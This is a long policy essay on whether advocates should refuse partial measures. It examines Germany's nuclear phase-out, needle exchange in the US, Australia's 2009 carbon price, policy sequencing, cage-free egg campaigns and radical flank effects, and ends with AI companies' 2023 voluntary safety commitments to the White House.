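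Accusing someone of applying a purity test can itself become a loyalty test. In a group that prides itself on being practical, a member who opposes too many deals may lose her standing as quickly as a member of a stricter group who accepts one. Her colleagues may then stop listening to her forecasts, including the accurate ones.

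## What refusals have cost: nuclear power, needle exchange and a carbon price

A refusal can do great harm whatever its motive, but researchers can only estimate that harm because nobody can observe the *counterfactual*, what would have happened if the advocates had accepted. They have made such estimates for Germany's nuclear exit and for American opposition to needle exchange. Australians have argued for years over what would have happened if the Greens had not helped to defeat a carbon price in 2009.

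### Why environmental groups turned against nuclear power

Some environmental groups once accepted nuclear power as the lesser evil. In 1966 the directors of the Sierra Club, a large American conservation group, approved a reactor site at Diablo Canyon in California because it would spare some dunes further down the coast. David Brower, the club's executive director, opposed the deal. He left in 1969 and founded Friends of the Earth, which became a leading opponent of nuclear power, and the Sierra Club turned against new reactors in 1974. Other campaigners came to the issue through their opposition to nuclear weapons. Greenpeace grew out of a 1971 voyage to protest against an American nuclear test in Alaska.

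Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented Friends of the Earth in Britain, gave the movement its best-known argument. In *Energy Strategy*, Lovins (1976) compared a "hard path" of large power stations with a "soft path" of energy efficiency and small renewable sources, with some fossil fuels as a bridge. He argued that civilian reactors helped nuclear weapons to spread, that guarding the waste would require a rigid, hierarchical society, and that nobody could calculate how likely or how bad an accident would be. He also argued that large grids would leave people dependent on remote experts and be easy to sabotage.

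Lovins wrote that nuclear power would still be unattractive if it were "clean, safe, economic, assured of ample fuel, and socially benign per se", because of the kind of energy economy it would lock people into. In his view, the industry would absorb money that the soft path needed, and people who had staked their careers on reactors would gain lasting influence over governments. This is a strategic refusal based on lock-in, although he had other reasons too.

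He also forecast that other countries would find it hard to continue with nuclear power if the United States phased out its own reactors and offered help with alternatives. The United States never tried this, so nobody has tested the forecast directly. But American power companies stopped ordering reactors after 1978, while France kept building and had more than 50 by 1990.

Lovins did not want coal to replace nuclear power. He warned that relying on coal would almost unavoidably double the carbon dioxide in the air early in the twenty-first century. But Germany closed its reactors while still burning a great deal of coal.

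### Germany's exit

In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, and the power company eventually gave up the project. The anti-nuclear movement helped create the German Green party, which entered national government with the Social Democrats in 1998. Two years later the coalition agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed course after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and closed eight of them. The last three shut in April 2023.

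Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated the cost of the reactor closures after 2011. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict each power plant's output from conditions such as demand and fuel prices. They then compared the closures with a counterfactual in which the reactors kept running. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

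In their 2019 working paper, the three economists put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The 2022 published article gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Since $12 billion was worth nearly €11 billion in 2019, even the top of the new range is about a quarter below the old estimate. Anyone who quotes the 1,100 deaths is using the working paper, which has the higher cost estimate. Deaths still account for most of the cost in the published article, so the total depends heavily on the value economists put on a life.

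The closures also reduced the risk of an accident. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at about ¥21.5 trillion, or roughly €175 billion. Suppose an accident in Germany would cost far more, say €1 trillion. By a rough calculation, the closures would be worth their cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had such an accident at least once every 125 to 333 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had suffered two disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years. At that rate, ten reactors would have one roughly every 700 years. This calculation leaves out the benefit of producing less waste, but it supports the economists' view that people would think the closures worthwhile only if they greatly overestimated the danger.

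Defenders of the exit reply that renewable energy filled the gap. Graichen and Hein (2021), writing for the clean-energy think tank Agora Energiewende, point out in *10 years after Fukushima* that nuclear output fell by 76 terawatt-hours (TWh) between 2010 and 2020 while renewable output rose by 150 TWh. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) Carbon emissions from power stations did not rise, and Germany exported more electricity after 2011.

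These facts are compatible with the economists' estimate. Graichen and Hein compare Germany in 2020 with Germany in 2010, whereas Jarvis and colleagues compare it with a hypothetical Germany that had both the new wind farms and the old reactors. Exports could rise after the closures and still be lower than they would have been if the reactors had kept running. Graichen and Hein accept that coal use would have fallen sooner if the reactors had stayed open and renewables had grown just as much.

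But they think it "highly questionable" that renewables would have grown so quickly without the exit. This is the strongest objection to the estimate. By their own figures, if about half of the growth in renewables, 76 of the 150 TWh, happened only because of the exit, the closures were no longer adding to fossil fuel use by 2020.

That seems too much to attribute to the exit. In 2010 Merkel's government set a target of 35% renewable electricity by 2020 in the same plan that extended the reactors' lives. Britain, with a much smaller electricity market and no policy of closing reactors early, increased its renewable output by more than 100 TWh over the same decade. Deschenes (2022) also reports in *Out of phase* that the main result holds after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The exit may have sped up renewables somewhat, which would make the true cost lower than the estimate.

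Estimates of the total toll differ widely. Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, put it at about 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026. They wrote the report for WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, and the Anthropocene Institute. They assumed that the reactors would have kept producing as much as in 2010, and that coal replaced 98% of the lost output until 2023. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, gives about a quarter of each figure, at 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes. Totals like these are nearly proportional to how much coal researchers assume the reactors would have displaced, so that assumption alone can add thousands of deaths to an estimate.

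Estimates that begin in 2011 also leave out any effects of the agreement of 2000. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The German Coal Conundrum* (2014) notes that statements by German politicians over the previous decade suggest that companies built new coal plants to replace nuclear ones. A large plant takes years to plan and build, so Merkel's decision in 2011 can't explain the coal plants that opened soon afterwards, but the agreement of 2000 might.

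Deaths from coal pollution were also harder to see than a nuclear accident would have been. Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out, and suggests that one reason is that a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power station.

Germany still produced 217 TWh of electricity from fossil fuels in 2025, according to *Wind and solar power overtake fossil fuels in Germany for first time* (Nam and Gabbatiss, 2026). Germany's reactors produced about 133 TWh in 2010, enough to cover roughly 60% of that. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the nuclear exit a "strategic mistake", but his government has ruled out a return to conventional nuclear power.

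### Finland's Greens change position

The Greens left Finland's government twice, in 2002 and 2014, because it approved new reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reported that their 2022 party conference voted by a large majority to call nuclear power "sustainable energy" and to demand faster approval of small reactors. Viite, a party group for members interested in science and technology, had existed since 2008. Palladium's *How Finland’s Green Party Chose Nuclear Power* (2022), a first-person account by a delegate who worked for the change, describes how pro-nuclear members joined the groups that drafted the new policy.

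The Finnish Greens have kept to this position. *The Green Party Programme* (2026) would let existing reactors run as long as the safety authority considers them safe, and would remove unnecessary rules that hold back new nuclear technology. But in 2024 the party acknowledged that it held a minority view among European Green parties.

It is hard to tell how many opponents changed their minds and how many lost the argument to newer members. Either way, the change shows that a party can give up a refusal it once left government over. It also suggests that opposition to nuclear power was not essential to being Green, at least in Finland.

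### Needle exchange and the fear of condoning drug use

People who inject drugs can catch HIV by sharing syringes. A needle exchange gives them clean syringes and takes back used ones, which prevents infections even if they keep injecting. Almost all American states had criminal laws against supplying or possessing syringes for illegal drugs in 1981, when doctors first observed AIDS among people who injected drugs, according to *State laws, syringe exchange, and HIV among persons who inject drugs* (Bramson, Des Jarlais and colleagues, 2015).

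In 1988 Congress banned federal funding for needle exchange unless the government found that it reduced HIV without encouraging drug use. Congress lifted the ban in 2009 and restored it two years later. At the end of 2015 it allowed federal money to pay for staff and other running costs, but still not for the needles.

Many opponents of needle exchange wanted people to stop using drugs altogether. They argued that a government that hands out needles condones drug use, and that children would notice. Barry McCaffrey, President Clinton's director of drug policy, opposed federal funding in 1998 partly because of the message it would send. Some who held this view expected drug use to rise, while others thought it wrong for the state to help anyone inject heroin, whether or not drug use rose.

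Other opponents feared that needle exchange would replace drug treatment. In New York, many Black ministers and politicians opposed the city's small pilot exchange, which opened in 1988. People in their neighbourhoods often waited a long time for treatment, and these leaders suspected that the city would settle for the cheaper option. Charles Rangel, Harlem's congressman, also argued that the government should provide treatment instead. Mayor David Dinkins closed the pilot in 1990, though he later accepted needle exchange.

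Politicians could have answered this second group's complaint by funding more treatment along with the needles. That offer would have done little for opponents who wanted abstinence or thought supplying needles was wrong. Treating all the opponents as moralists would have hidden a practical compromise.

There was less early evidence for needle exchange than supporters sometimes implied. Drug Policy Facts quotes a summary of early reviews in which one team linked exchanges to less risky behaviour but found no clear evidence of fewer HIV infections. In 1995, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that exchanges could prevent HIV and did not increase drug use, as New Scientist (1995) reported, but the panel acknowledged that the evidence on effectiveness was weak.

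In 1997 Susan Hurley and colleagues compared cities around the world and found that the share of drug injectors with HIV rose by an average of 5.9% a year in 52 cities without needle exchanges and fell by 5.8% a year in 29 cities with them. Cities that open exchanges may also do more testing and treatment, so the exchanges may not account for the whole difference. A Montreal study published the same year found more new infections among people who used the exchange than among those who didn't. Its researchers warned opponents against treating this as proof of harm, since the exchange seemed to attract people who already took the greatest risks.

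Later research mostly supports the claim that needle exchanges don't spread drug use. In Seattle, people who had recently started using an exchange were about five times as likely to enter treatment as drug users who had never been to one. This partly answers the fear that treatment would be neglected, although people who chose to visit the exchange may already have been more willing to seek help. The best recent evidence for caution is a 2022 study by the economist Analisa Packham, which found that new American exchanges cut HIV diagnoses by up to 18% but were followed by more opioid deaths and hospital admissions. If she is right, an exchange that opens where fentanyl is common needs to do more than supply needles.

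### Counting the preventable infections

Lurie and Drucker (1997), in *An opportunity lost*, estimated how many HIV infections the United States could have prevented by adopting a national needle exchange programme in 1987. Their formula multiplied the effectiveness of exchanges by how widely people would have used them, and added infections passed on to sexual partners and children. They concluded that the programme could have prevented between 4,394 and 9,666 infections by 1995. Business Wire's *Lack Of Needle Exchange Programs* (1997) gives their figures for individual cities, which range from 2,308 infections in New York to 14 in Gary, Indiana.

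The low estimate assumes that exchanges would have reduced new infections by 15%, and the high one assumes 33%. Both imply the same pool of about 29,300 infections that the programme could have affected. If exchanges were much less effective and reduced infections by only 5%, they would have prevented about 1,500.

In 1998 Clinton's health secretary, Donna Shalala, announced that exchanges met both conditions Congress had set, but she did not release the money. In a statement from Public Citizen, the campaign group where he worked, Lurie called the decision "in effect a death sentence" for thousands of people. Clinton later said he had been wrong. Lurie and Drucker replied in *Letter on Former President Clinton’s Mea Culpa on Needle Exchange Programs* (2002) that exchanges could have prevented up to 17,000 infections during his presidency. This is the upper end of an estimate for a later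 period, so it doesn't replace the range for 1987 to 1995.

The best objection to these figures is that federal money alone would not have created a national programme. Many states would also have had to change their syringe laws, and drug users would have had to use the exchanges. Human Rights Watch reported in 2003 that Americans were still sharing syringes in disturbing numbers, although parts of the country had exchanges by then. The figures are a reasonable measure of what the country lost by having no national programme, but the funding ban caused only part of that loss.

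An outbreak in rural Indiana later showed how quickly a delay in allowing needle exchange could do harm. Scott County had about 24,000 residents and almost no HIV before late 2014, when the virus began to spread among people injecting a prescription painkiller. State law prohibited needle exchanges. Governor Mike Pence opposed them as drug policy, but in March 2015 he declared an emergency and allowed a temporary one. By November health workers had diagnosed 181 people with HIV, and the total eventually passed 200.

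In 2018 Gregg Gonsalves and Forrest Crawford used a model to estimate that if officials had responded earlier, at the start of 2013, they could have prevented at least 127 HIV infections. The modelled response includes testing and treatment, so the 127 can't all be credited to clean needles. Syringe sharing fell sharply and new infections became rare after the exchange opened, but those changes can't all be credited to the exchange either.

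By 2021 the exchange had operated for six years and infections had dropped, but the county's commissioners voted that year to close it. One of them still objected to supplying needles, which he compared with buying whiskey for an alcoholic.

The break-even share described earlier is useful to someone who wants abstinence. If needle exchange doesn't change the chance that people give up drugs, even a modest reduction in infections makes it worth accepting. An opponent who still refuses needs evidence that the exchange increases drug use or overdose deaths, or has to rely on the principle that the state should not take part.

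### Australia's carbon price

In 2009 the Australian prime minister, Kevin Rudd, proposed the Carbon Pollution Reduction Scheme, a cap-and-trade system that would have cut emissions to 5% below their 2000 level by 2020, or by up to 25% if other countries made a strong enough agreement. The Australian Greens wanted a cut of at least 25% whatever other countries did. They also objected to the free permits and compensation for coal power stations and heavy industry. Rudd increased both when he negotiated with the conservative opposition to get the bill through the Senate.

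The Greens argued that the scheme would lock in failure. The government would set caps five years ahead, and companies that had bought permits would expect compensation if a later government tightened the rules. Companies could also buy unlimited foreign carbon credits instead of cutting their own emissions.

On 1 December 2009 the opposition replaced its leader, Malcolm Turnbull, who supported the deal, with Tony Abbott, who opposed it. The Senate rejected the bill the next day by 41 votes to 33. Two senators from Turnbull's party voted for it, and all five Greens voted against. If the Greens had voted for it and no other vote had changed, it would have passed by 38 to 36.

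Rudd shelved the scheme in April 2010 and lost his job two months later. That year's election left his successor, Julia Gillard, dependent on the Greens and independents, and together they passed a stronger law in 2011. It set an initial price of A$23 a tonne, compared with A$10 under the earlier scheme, limited the use of foreign credits and raised the 2050 target from a 60% cut to 80%. It also came with new public bodies to finance clean energy. Marianna O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo estimated that the carbon price reduced electricity emissions by 11 to 17 million tonnes over its two years. Abbott won the 2013 election after promising to abolish it, and parliament repealed it in July 2014.

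Labor politicians have long blamed the Greens for this outcome. They argue that people would have had several years to get used to the 2009 scheme before Abbott could repeal it, and that businesses holding valuable permits would have had reason to defend it. The lock-in that the Greens feared might then have protected the law. Passing it in 2009 would also have spared Gillard the most damaging charge against her, that she had broken an election promise not to introduce a carbon tax.

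The Greens reply that they rejected a bad law and helped to write a better one within two years. Labor had chosen to bargain with the conservatives, and after the defeat it declined the Greens' offer of a temporary carbon price of A$20 a tonne. Abbott already led the opposition when the Senate voted, so he might have campaigned just as successfully against the 2009 scheme. The scheme's effect on emissions might also have been small, because the price of the main type of foreign credit had fallen below €1 a tonne by the end of 2012.

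Both sides can be right about part of this. Suppose the weak scheme would have achieved 20 units of benefit a year and the strong law achieved 50 a year for two years, or 100 in total. The weak scheme would have had to last more than five years to do better. If it had started in 2011 and Abbott had repealed it in 2014, it would have achieved only 60. If it had survived until 2021, it would have achieved 200. These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends mainly on how long the scheme would have lasted. (The new clean energy bodies outlived the carbon price, which adds something to the Greens' side.)

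The Greens faced a similar choice in 2023, when another Labor government wanted to strengthen the Safeguard Mechanism, which limits emissions from the country's largest industrial sites. The Greens asked for a ban on new coal and gas projects. Labor refused, but agreed to a legal ceiling on the sites' total emissions, and the Greens voted for the bill. Their leader, Adam Bandt, said the party would keep fighting new coal and gas projects. By accepting the bill on conditions, the Greens got a stronger law than Labor had first proposed.

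### How firm are the counterfactuals?

The German counterfactual requires the least guesswork because the reactors already existed. When one closed, other plants had to produce the electricity or customers had to use less, and hourly records show which plants usually made up the difference. The estimate could be lower if the phase-out built political support for renewables, but it would be zero only if the phase-out explained an implausibly large part of their growth. There is good reason to believe that closing reactors before coal plants caused many deaths, though any particular total is much less certain.

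It is also fairly certain that needle exchange would have prevented infections, because a clean syringe can't pass on somebody else's HIV. The number of infections is less certain than Lurie and Drucker's precise figures make it look, because it depends on how many people would have used the exchanges and whether dozens of states would have changed their laws. Scott County is a smaller and clearer case because one state's officials had the power to act earlier, but they would have had to notice the danger in a place with hardly any HIV.

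The Australian counterfactual is much weaker. It depends on how politicians would have responded to one another over several years, beginning with the two senators who crossed the floor, who might have voted differently if the bill had been about to pass. Any estimate of the emissions cuts lost in the 2009 vote would rest mostly on a guess about whether Abbott could have repealed the scheme.

These cases can't show how often refusal is a mistake. People are more likely to estimate the harm a refusal did if they already suspect it was a mistake, and they would have little reason to do so for a campaign that turned down a weak law and soon won a lasting ban.

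## Reforms that lead to further reform, and reforms that end it

The Australian Greens expected a weak carbon price to block a stronger one, while Labor thought a weak price would have created its own defenders. They disagreed about what follows a partial win, which gives some people new money or power. The chance of the full remedy then depends largely on whether those people want to go further.

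### Checklists for reforms

Socialists argued for decades about whether to seek improvements under capitalism or hold out for revolution. The Austrian-French writer André Gorz tried to get past this choice in *A Strategy for Labor*, published in French in 1964 and in English in 1967, according to Democracy Uprising's *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (2021). He proposed "non-reformist reforms", which Jacobin's *André Gorz’s Non-Reformist Reforms Show How We Can Transform the World Today* (2021) describes as bringing immediate gains while also building strength for a wider struggle.

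In an essay of the same period, Gorz asked whether it was reformist to demand 500,000 new homes a year. He thought nobody could tell from the number alone, because the state could provide tenants with the same number of homes in different ways. It could subsidise private builders, which would strengthen the property industry, or it could expropriate the land and build the homes as a public service, which would weaken the industry.

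Prison abolitionists turned this kind of reasoning into practical tests. In 1974 the Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen advised campaigners to seek "negative" reforms, which remove part of the prison system, and to be wary of "positive" ones, which improve it and so make it look more legitimate. Critical Resistance, an American abolitionist group, later published a chart for judging proposed changes to policing. The criteria are whether a proposal cuts police funding, challenges the belief that police make people safer, takes away some police tools and tactics, and reduces the scale of policing. Ending paid leave for officers under investigation passes, but body cameras fail because they bring the police more money and equipment.

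A campaigner can apply the chart in a few minutes because it requires no forecasting, but this is also its weakness. It shows only whether a step shrinks the institution now, and a smaller institution may be easier to defend. If a state closes its most notorious prison, the campaign may lose the example that brought in most of its supporters. A strict reading of the chart would also count against better medical care for prisoners, even if that care saved many lives, because it would raise the prison budget. The chart is most useful for choosing between reforms that would do about the same amount of good.

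People use Gorz's own term even more loosely. Democracy Uprising's *Making Our Demands Both Practical and Visionary* notes that everyone from anarchists to left-liberals has used it, often to defend demands such as Medicare for All.

### Early winners who want more

Political scientists have a more detailed theory of how weak measures lead to strong ones, called *policy sequencing*. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, observed that California and the European Union mostly supported clean technology before they put a price on carbon. This support made the technology cheaper and created businesses with an interest in tougher climate policy. *Key predictors for climate policy support and political mobilization* (2023) gives a version of the theory in which voters who first benefit from renewable energy subsidies may later be more willing to accept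 a carbon price.

*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes how this worked in Germany. In 2000, solar power there needed about €500 per megawatt-hour in support. The government guaranteed producers a fixed price, the market grew, and costs fell until solar power was almost competitive with fossil fuels. That made it easier for Germany to raise its renewable energy targets. The guarantee also attracted new investors and manufacturers, who defended the policy when the big power companies resisted it. In California, green businesses helped protect the state's climate law from a ballot measure in 2010.

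*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) looked for the same order in the G20 and other large economies. Countries with a national carbon price had adopted it after almost every other type of climate policy, and those that already had more policies in place tended to set a higher price. The move from other policies to a carbon price took 5 to 18 years on average.

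This is weaker support for the theory than it appears. Linsenmeier and colleagues inferred the order from countries that adopted a carbon price, so they can't show how often the sequence stalls. About 150 countries had no national carbon price at the end of 2020. They also left out Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark because the policy data was incomplete. Those countries began taxing carbon in the early 1990s, when they had few earlier climate policies to build on.

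The United States tried to start such a sequence with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered companies large incentives to produce clean energy and equipment. Its designers hoped that the new jobs would win support from both parties. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* reports that 85% of the investment was due to go to Republican-held districts. In 2025 Congress repealed much of the Act anyway. Of the 20 districts due to gain most from one of its manufacturing tax credits, 17 had Republican representatives, and The Spokesman-Review reported that all 17 voted for the repeal.

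One reason may be that voters didn't connect the projects with the law. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, found that people living near a new project were more likely to notice it but no more likely to credit the Biden administration. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that in surveys of more than 5,000 people, 49% thought their governor was at least partly responsible and 41% gave Biden some credit. The Act also had only three years to create supporters, whereas Germany's solar industry had more than a decade.

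Even a successful sequence doesn't remove the need for the harder measure. Green (2026), in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, found that if the United States begins with subsidies, it will still need penalties of about the same size later to reach the same long-term cuts.

### Early winners who want to stop

In the early 1990s, many economists feared that people who lost their jobs or savings would vote to reverse market reforms in the former communist countries. Voters threw out several reforming governments, but the reforms mostly survived. In *Winners Take All*, Hellman (1998) argued that the more serious obstacle to further reform was people who had grown rich from the first reforms.

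Suppose the managers of a state company can buy oil at a subsidised price of $5 a barrel, and a reform lets them sell it abroad for $20. They will fight the next reform, which would free the domestic price and wipe out their $15 profit. They want reform to stop where it is, and they don't want communism back either, since they couldn't export oil under it. Hellman called this outcome a *partial reform equilibrium*.

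His figures fit the theory. In 1994 the economies of the most advanced reformers were on average 83% as large as in 1989, and those of the slowest reformers were 72% as large. In the two groups in between, economies had shrunk to 65% and 57% of their 1989 size, and inequality had risen fastest. So the countries that reformed halfway did worse, on average, than those that hardly reformed. Hellman warned that such evidence couldn't prove causation. Poland and the Czech Republic, for example, reformed quickly but were also close to rich Western markets.

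In both sequencing and Hellman's theory, a partial measure creates people with a stake in it, but their interests differ. A company that makes solar panels profits from a subsidy and would profit again from a tax on coal. The oil exporters profit only while the reform is incomplete. Sequencing predicts progress when the next step would make the early winners richer, provided they are organised and know where their money comes from. Hellman's theory predicts a halt when the next step would make them poorer and they have enough influence to stop it.

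One law can create both groups. Germany paid for its support of renewables with a surcharge that raised electricity prices. By 2016, more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, were at least partly exempt. The exemptions reduced opposition to the law, but they also gave heavy industry a privilege to defend. Such privileges don't always last. The European Union at first gave power companies free permits in its carbon market, then made them buy permits at auction.

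Before accepting a measure, advocates can ask who will profit from it and whether the next step would end that profit. If it would, they can ask for an expiry date while those who will profit are still too weak to block it.

### Animal welfare and the end of animal farming

Animal advocates have argued about these effects for at least 30 years. In *Rain Without Thunder* (1996), the American legal scholar Gary Francione argued that welfare reforms would never lead to the end of animal use. He wrote that as long as the law treats animals as property, it will protect them only as far as their owners find profitable, and that reforms will make the public more comfortable about eating them. He wanted advocates to promote veganism instead. But he accepted some bans as steps towards abolition, if they ended a practice outright and didn't replace it with a supposedly kinder form of exploitation,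 which would rule out moving hens from cages to crowded barns.

An advocate might fear that a partial reform will block stronger ones. In 2011, for example, the Humane Society of the United States and the main association of American egg producers agreed to ask Congress for a law that would nearly double the space for each caged hen over about 15 years. The Humane Farming Association, another animal protection group, opposed the bill because it would have written cages into federal law and overridden stricter state rules. Beef and pork producers also opposed it because they feared similar rules for their own animals, and Congress never passed it.

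Advocates then won promises from restaurants and supermarkets to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from about 6% in the early 2010s to about 40% in 2024. It might have risen much less if farmers had recently spent billions on larger cages, so the Humane Farming Association may well have been right. But roughly 180 million hens were still in cages in 2024, and most of them had none of the extra space the bill would have given them.

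European experience suggests that the larger cages would not have been permanent. The European Union banned bare cages from 2012 and allowed bigger ones with perches and nests. More than half of its hens lived in these bigger cages soon afterwards, but only about 40% did a decade later. Austria and Germany passed laws to end their use. The European Commission promised to propose an EU-wide ban by the end of 2023 but missed the deadline.

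Companies have kept their promises more often than sceptics expected. By 2023 nearly 1,000 companies had gone cage-free, which was 88% of those whose deadline had passed. This figure leaves out promises that weren't yet due, some of which were harder to keep. The American supermarket chain Kroger, for instance, replaced its promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025 with a goal of about 70% by 2030.

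There is good evidence that cage reforms lead to further cage reforms. Californians voted in 2008 to give hens more room, and in 2018 they voted to ban cages and the sale of eggs from caged hens. Michigan's egg producers supported a cage-free law in 2019. A farmer who has already paid for cage-free barns gains when competitors have to pay for them too, just as a solar company gains from a tax on coal.

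That farmer would lose everything from a ban on egg farming. Hellman's theory therefore predicts that the alliance between farmers and advocates will end once the cages are gone, which is roughly what Francione feared. That prediction hasn't really been tested, because no country is close to banning egg farming. Americans ate more eggs per person in 2023 than in 2008, so the cage campaigns haven't put them off eggs.

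Studies of public opinion don't support the claim that reforms make people complacent about animal farming. Jamie Harris, Ali Ladak and Maya Mathur ran an experiment with about 1,500 Americans and found no clear sign that reading about welfare reforms made people more or less opposed to animal farming. Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk found that press coverage of animal welfare slightly reduced American demand for pork and poultry, and that people spent the money on foods other than meat. Advocates who want to abolish animal farming have little reason to think cage-free campaigns delay abolition much, and those campaigns spare hens a great deal of suffering in the meantime.

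### Copying the egg campaigns in AI

Some AI safety advocates argue that their movement should copy these campaigns because they succeeded. In animal advocacy, Compassion in World Farming works closely with companies, while The Humane League threatens them with protests and bad publicity if they refuse. In 2023 the AI safety movement had plenty of policy researchers and a few protest groups, but hardly any professional campaigners who pressed one company at a time for a specific change.

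A former Humane League campaigner welcomed the idea but doubted that it would transfer easily. In the campaigner's experience, a company gives in when resisting would cost more than complying. A restaurant chain can work out the cost of cage-free eggs, which is usually modest. If the eggs cost an extra $1 million a year and a campaign threatens $2 million in lost business, the chain will switch. An AI company won't give in to a threat of $2 million, or even $200 million, if it thinks a six-month delay could lose it the lead in a market worth trillions.

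Another advocate replied that a company in a close race is also easier to hurt, because any disruption might let its rivals get ahead. The campaigner accepted this and became less sure of the objection. The objection probably still holds for a demand to stop training models, which would make the company lose its place in the race. It applies less to demands that would set the company back less, such as letting outsiders test a model before release.

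Advocates also need to say exactly what they want. Food companies readily promise to care about animal welfare, but a promise to meet a certified cage-free standard is much easier to enforce. In 2023 campaigners had no comparable standard for AI testing. The campaigns for slower-growing chickens offer one solution. Advocates didn't yet know which breeds were best, so they got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a named certifier approved after further research.

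### How refusal can help moderates

A group that turns down a partial measure can make it easier for others to win one. The sociologist Herbert Haines named this the *radical flank effect*. He studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that white donors gave more to moderate groups as Black protest became more radical (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). The effect can also be negative if the public blames the whole movement for what its most extreme members do.

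Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one campaign group, then about a second, moderate group whose description never changed. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better farm conditions or an end to all use of animals for food. It either held peaceful demonstrations or blocked traffic and threw animal blood over delivery trucks.

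Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a different scale in the climate experiment. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

This matters because a group that rejects a partial measure has radical demands but may use ordinary tactics. Support for the moderate group was 70.2 when the climate group peacefully demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year, and 68.4 when it peacefully asked for a 15-year phase-out of some uses. That difference could easily be chance. So a group that writes polite articles against every compromise probably does little to make compromise more popular.

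Researchers have also studied a real campaign, the British group Just Stop Oil's week of disruption on the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes surveys taken before and after the protests. According to Social Change Lab, the research group that ran the surveys, 1,415 people answered both times. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

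The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time and may explain part of the rise. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil showed no increase in support for climate policies, and those who already disliked environmental groups may have become slightly more hostile to such policies. Just Stop Oil is also an imperfect example of refusal. It demanded an end to new oil and gas licences, and a supporter told Waging Nonviolence (2023) that this moderate demand was meant to balance the group's radical tactics.

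Other studies found no benefit for moderates, or found harm. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with 8,001 people in France. Blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure reduced support for the protesters, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, without benefiting the moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protests turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, likewise concluded that Just Stop Oil hadn't turned the public against net zero policies, though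 its effect on support for the climate movement was less clear.

The benefit to moderates is therefore real in some settings, but small and unreliable. Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which may have sharpened the contrast. They also expect the effect to shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the radicals and moderates are one group.

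These studies measured public opinion, but refusal may matter more in negotiations. An egg buyer who faces protests from The Humane League has good reason to return Compassion in World Farming's calls. The buyer would feel the pressure even if the protesters' theory of reform were completely wrong. But this works only if the company can end most of the pressure by making a deal, since it gains less from one if the protesters will be just as angry afterwards.

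Refusal is also much more dangerous when the refusers have enough votes to block the measure. Suppose moderates have a 40% chance of passing a law that would remove 30% of a harm, so that on average it would remove 12%. If angry campaigners outside parliament raise that chance to 50%, their refusal removes an extra 3% of the harm on average. If the campaigners hold the deciding votes and vote against the law, it fails and the 12% is lost. The Australian Greens, with five votes in the Senate, had to consider this risk, while the Humane Farming Association had no votes in Congress.

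## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

Campaigners have even less say over a company's promise than over a law, because an AI company can publish or withdraw a safety commitment without asking anybody. Campaigners can only praise the promise, criticise it or use it to ask for more, and they have argued about which to do since 2023. Companies have since kept some of their promises, broken others and rewritten many.

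### The White House promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. They said they would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, share what they learned about risks, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also said they would protect their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The other four promises covered labels for AI-generated content, public reports on what models can and can't do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

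Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The first version applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so it required very little of a company that stayed just behind the leaders. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

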